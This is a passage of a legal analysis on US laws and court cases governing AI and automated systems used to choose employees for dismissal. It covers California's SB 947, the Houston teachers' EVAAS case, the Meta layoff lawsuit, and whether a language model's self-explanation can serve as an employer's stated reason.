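Since October 2025, California's civil rights regulations have applied the state's employment discrimination law to automated decision systems. According to Carlton Fields' *Lawsuit Challenges Meta's Use of Artificial Intelligence to Make Layoff Decisions*, the regulations forbid systems that have a disparate impact based on disability or sex, meaning systems that disadvantage one group more than another. Employers must keep the relevant data for four years, which would help someone contesting a dismissal, but the regulations don't entitle a dismissed employee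 to an explanation.

California's privacy agency has adopted rules for larger businesses that use automated technology for decisions such as dismissal. From January 2027, these businesses must, on request, explain the system's logic well enough for the person affected to understand how it used their data to produce its output. They must also say how they used that output. As under the GDPR, the right to an explanation depends on how much a human was involved in the decision. It does not apply if someone who can interpret the output reviews it with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision.

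SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, focuses on dismissal and discipline. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office's *Legislature Approves No Robo Bosses Act of 2026* (2026) describes it as the first such law in the country. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), which reproduces the enacted text, shows how it will work from July 2027:

1. An employer may not rely solely on an automated system to dismiss or discipline someone.
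2. If it relies primarily on the system's output, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews.
3. If the reviewer finds the output inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, or can't corroborate it, the employer may not use it for the decision.
4. The employer must give the employee a separate written notice that it relied primarily on the system and that a human reviewed the decision.
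5. The employee can then ask for a meaningful, objective description of their own data that the system used.

The law covers systems based on statistical modelling as well as AI, so it would apply equally to a logistic regression and a fine-tuned language model. But the notice does not have to state why the employee lost their job, and a description of their data does not have to show how each item affected the score, so an employer could comply without SHAP or a self-explanation. For the example employee, "overtime: yes; years at company: 2; job satisfaction: 1" might be enough. The employee could spot an outdated overtime entry in that list, but could not tell from it that overtime was the main reason for the high score.

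The corroboration rule has a similar weakness. A reviewer may use the same data that produced the score, and could confirm that the employee works overtime and joined two years ago. This would verify the record without showing that the employee should be dismissed. Reviewing the employee's work would be more useful, but the law does not clearly require it.

Much will also depend on the meaning of "primarily", which SB 947 does not define. If a manager uses a score to draw up a shortlist and then chooses from it on other grounds, the employer could argue that no notice is due. Once someone shows that the employer used a system to make a decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This provision first mentions a "disciplinary or deactivation decision" and only later a "termination decision", which could also lead to disputes.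 Each violation carries a civil penalty of $500, and people who sue can also seek damages.

SB 947 also prohibits employers from using an automated system to infer protected characteristics. An auditor who tests for proxies by training a classifier to predict sex from the other columns may be doing something close to this. The law covers systems that support decisions with a material effect on people, so an audit kept separate from decisions about staff probably falls outside it. An employer would still be wise to document that separation.

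In May 2026, Colorado replaced its broad 2024 AI Act, which had not yet taken effect, with the narrower SB 26-189. The new law covers automated systems that materially influence important decisions, including employment decisions. After an adverse decision, the organisation that used the system has 30 days to give the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The person can ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a human reconsider the decision. A short account supported by counterfactual tests would work well as the required description, but a bare list of attributions would not, because it leaves out how the employer used the score.

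Illinois requires less explanation. Since January 2026, HB 3773 has required employers to notify employees when they use AI in decisions about discharge, discipline, promotion and other matters. It also prohibits employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for protected groups. An employer can satisfy the notice requirement without explaining any individual prediction.

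### Notices about mass layoffs

Other state laws concern whether AI replaced people's work, which has little to do with how the employer chose whom to dismiss. California's SB 951 requires employers to say whether AI replaced jobs in the advance notices they already give before large layoffs. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the law applies when AI or automation wholly or substantially causes displacement by replacing or automating jobs. If falling sales cause a layoff and a language model picks whom to dismiss, SB 951 does not seem to require the employer to mention the model.

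Since 2025, New York has asked employers whether their layoffs are related to AI. Giella (2026) reports in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* that no notice filed in the first year cited AI. Over the first eleven months of 2026, the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray and Christmas attributed 142,393 job cuts nationwide to AI, or 21% of the total. The two figures cover different places and kinds of layoff, but the contrast suggests that New York's notices may miss many AI-related layoffs. Michael Goldfarb, an employment lawyer whom Giella interviewed, blames the lack of clear guidance on what counts as AI-related.

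Connecticut's law took effect in October 2026, according to Giella. Layoff notices under it also address whether AI or other technological change contributed to the cuts. The example employee would not learn from any of these notices why they lost their job while a colleague kept theirs.

### Defending a selection in a discrimination case

US discrimination law gives employers an incentive to explain their selections even where no statute requires written reasons. In a claim of intentional discrimination, an employee first presents evidence that could suggest discrimination. The employer must then state a lawful reason, and the employee can try to show that it is a pretext. In *Texas Department of Community Affairs v. Burdine* (1981), the Supreme Court required the employer's reason to be clear and reasonably specific. "The model gave you a high score" would be a poor answer, because the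 employee would not know what to rebut.

An employee can also challenge a neutral-looking criterion that disadvantages a protected group, without proving that the employer intended to discriminate. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, which covers race, sex, religion and other characteristics, the employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. The employee normally has to identify the particular practice that caused the disadvantage, but the statute allows a challenge to the whole decision process if its parts can't be separated for analysis. That could matter for a language model, because its use of pay can't easily be separated from its use of a survey comment.

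In *Meacham v. Knolls Atomic Power Laboratory* (2008), managers at a government contractor chose whom to lay off by scoring employees on performance, flexibility and critical skills, and adding points for years of service. Of the 31 people laid off, 30 were at least 40 years old. The Supreme Court held that under federal age discrimination law the employer, not the employees, has to prove that it used reasonable factors other than age to make such a selection.

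Coefficients or SHAP values can help an employer identify which features produced a gap between groups, but they can't show that those features were suitable criteria. Suppose a longer commute raises attrition scores and the employer dismisses more women as a result. A SHAP chart could show that the model consistently used commuting distance, but the employer would still have to show why distance mattered for the work that remained.

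An older European case deals more directly with opacity. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice considered a pay system in which employees could not tell how the company had set their wages. It held that if women earned less on average across a relatively large group, the employer had to prove that the system did not discriminate. The case concerned pay, but a court could apply similar reasoning to an opaque layoff score.

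In April 2025, the US president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact claims. The order did not repeal Title VII or stop employees from suing, and states can enforce their own laws.

### The Houston teachers

The US Constitution also forbids the state to take away certain protected interests, including some public jobs, without due process. Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test results had improved compared with a statistical prediction. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software called EVAAS and kept the method secret. The district used low scores as a ground for ending teachers' contracts.

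The teachers' union and several teachers sued. The teachers could see their scores and general descriptions of the method, but without the data and code, neither they nor their expert could reproduce a score. An error in one teacher's data could affect other teachers' scores, and the district did not routinely rerun the analysis to correct mistakes.

In May 2017, a federal judge rejected the teachers' other constitutional claims but allowed their due process claim to go to trial, because a teacher who could not check the calculation had no meaningful way to contest a mistake. The judge did not require SAS to publish its software, since the district could protect both the teachers and the trade secrets if it stopped using the scores for dismissals. In a settlement that October, the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss a teacher who could not verify them. It also paid $237,000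 towards the teachers' legal costs.

A published formula and the teacher's complete data would have met this objection. A SHAP chart from the vendor would probably not have, because a teacher would have had to trust both the score and the chart. A language model's written reasons would have been even harder for a teacher to check by recalculation. The ruling doesn't bind private employers, and the case settled before a higher court could review it.

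### The Meta employees

In the dispute over Meta's 2026 layoffs, the employees don't know whether there was a score. The company announced in April that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly a tenth of its workforce. Sellers (2026) reports in *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* that 26 employees sued on 13 July, alleging that Meta had used several AI-assisted systems to rank people for dismissal. These included a language-model assistant called Metamate, productivity scores based on keystrokes and messages, and records of how much each person used AI.

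The employees say these systems kept scoring them while they were on medical, parental or disability leave. People on leave send few messages and use little AI, so their scores would fall. *Meta sued for AI-driven layoffs targeting employees on protected leave* (Tilo, 2026) describes one plaintiff as a scientist whom Meta selected for layoff two days before she gave birth. Another plaintiff alleges that his manager attributed his lower rating to the "broken time" when an injury kept him from working.

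Federal law does not protect people on leave from a genuine layoff, but Human Resources Director notes that employers covered by the Family and Medical Leave Act can't count protected leave against an employee. A faithful explanation of an employee's score could therefore be decisive evidence. An attribution showing that the score fell because of low activity during leave would support the employee's claim, but that part of the claim would fail if such activity had no effect on any score.

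Meta denies that AI selected anyone. According to Sellers, an HR director stated in a declaration that business leaders chose people using documented criteria, including performance ratings, tenure, location, specialised skills and job level. The director added that leave, disability and other protected characteristics played no part.

Both sides could be partly right. If people made every selection but relied on ratings that leave had lowered, the leave could still have affected the outcome. The same would be true if managers had used AI-assisted reviews to set those ratings. Showing that people made the selections therefore does not by itself refute the allegation, though the allegation is not proof that the inputs were faulty.

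Judge William Orrick refused on 17 July to halt the dismissals. He found that the employees' claims raised serious questions. He did not find that they were likely to win, because the two sides' statements conflicted and the employees had not yet been able to test Meta's evidence. He also held that arbitration, a private process their contracts require, could later compensate them for most of the harm. He was more concerned about four employees on work visas, who might have to leave the country, and ordered Meta to file a further declaration.

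Orrick summarized the employees' difficulty by saying "they were not in the rooms where it happened," according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026). He said he could change his mind if they produced evidence of whether and how Meta had used AI improperly, according to a Reuters analysis on the website of Euronext, a stock exchange operator. But Meta holds most of that evidence.

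The employees then sought a preliminary injunction, a longer-lasting order. Meta argued that this would set "a dangerous and unworkable precedent" (MLex, *Meta opposes injunction for laid-off employees*, 2026) and that the employees could seek every remedy in the arbitrations they had already begun. At a hearing on 24 August, Orrick said they were unlikely to get the injunction. The evidence so far had not persuaded Orrick that they would probably win (Miller, *US judge skeptical of Meta workers' AI layoff claims, points to arbitration*, 2026). He suggested that they pursue their request for an independent audit in arbitration.

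Neither the July ruling nor the August remarks settled whether AI influenced the layoffs. The public may never find out, because arbitration is confidential. An employee who proved that a ranking penalised people for taking leave might be unable to share the evidence with colleagues in the same position.

SB 947 would help employees in a similar California case after July 2027, but perhaps less than it seems. The burden of proof would shift to the employer only after the employees produced some evidence that it had used an automated system. If the employer believed that its leaders had relied mainly on other criteria, it would send no notice, and the employees might never suspect that a score had influenced the decision.

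### A self-explanation as the employer's reason

Suppose a fine-tuned language model recommends dismissing the example employee and writes that the employee has missed six deadlines. Could the manager put this claim in the dismissal letter?

If the law requires a ground for dismissal, the manager can treat the generated explanation as a lead. They could check the deadlines against work records, ask the employee what happened and decide whether the failures justify dismissal. If so, the missed deadlines are the employer's reason, whether or not they affected the model's score. The employer makes no claim about the model in the dismissal letter.

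It does matter if the manager dismissed the employee because of the score and looked for the deadlines afterwards. The reason in the letter would then not be the real one. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing* (2000), the US Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination when it finds that an employer's stated reason is false, if the employee has also made out an initial case. An employer that generates a polished reason afterwards could therefore weaken its position.

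The case is harder when the manager sincerely believes an unfaithful explanation. The model might have scored the employee higher because she is a woman, while the explanation mentions only deadlines. US courts often ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, and here the manager did. The letter would accurately state the manager's reason but not what produced the model's score.

The law on biased supervisors is an imperfect comparison. In *Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (2011), the Supreme Court held that an employer can be liable when a biased supervisor's report leads an unbiased manager to dismiss someone. But the supervisor must have intended that result, and it is hard to say what would count as intent in a language model. A disparate-impact claim does not require intent, though the employee would need evidence about a group and not just herself.

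When the law requires an account of how the system used a person's data, as the GDPR and the coming California privacy rules do, an untested self-explanation should not be enough, because plausible prose is weak evidence of that use. The employer could still use the text as a draft. If the draft lists the missed deadlines as decisive, the employer can remove them from the record and run the model several times. The employer can report the result in plain words if the prediction changes reliably, and should otherwise delete the claim. The employer would also need to test features that the text never mentioned, since checking only the stated reasons can't reveal an omission.

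Employers should keep the original text even if they don't use it. If the model cited low commitment and the dismissal letter cites a reorganisation, the employee's lawyer would have a good reason to ask what the manager relied on. The difference does not prove that the letter is false, because the manager may have ignored the model.
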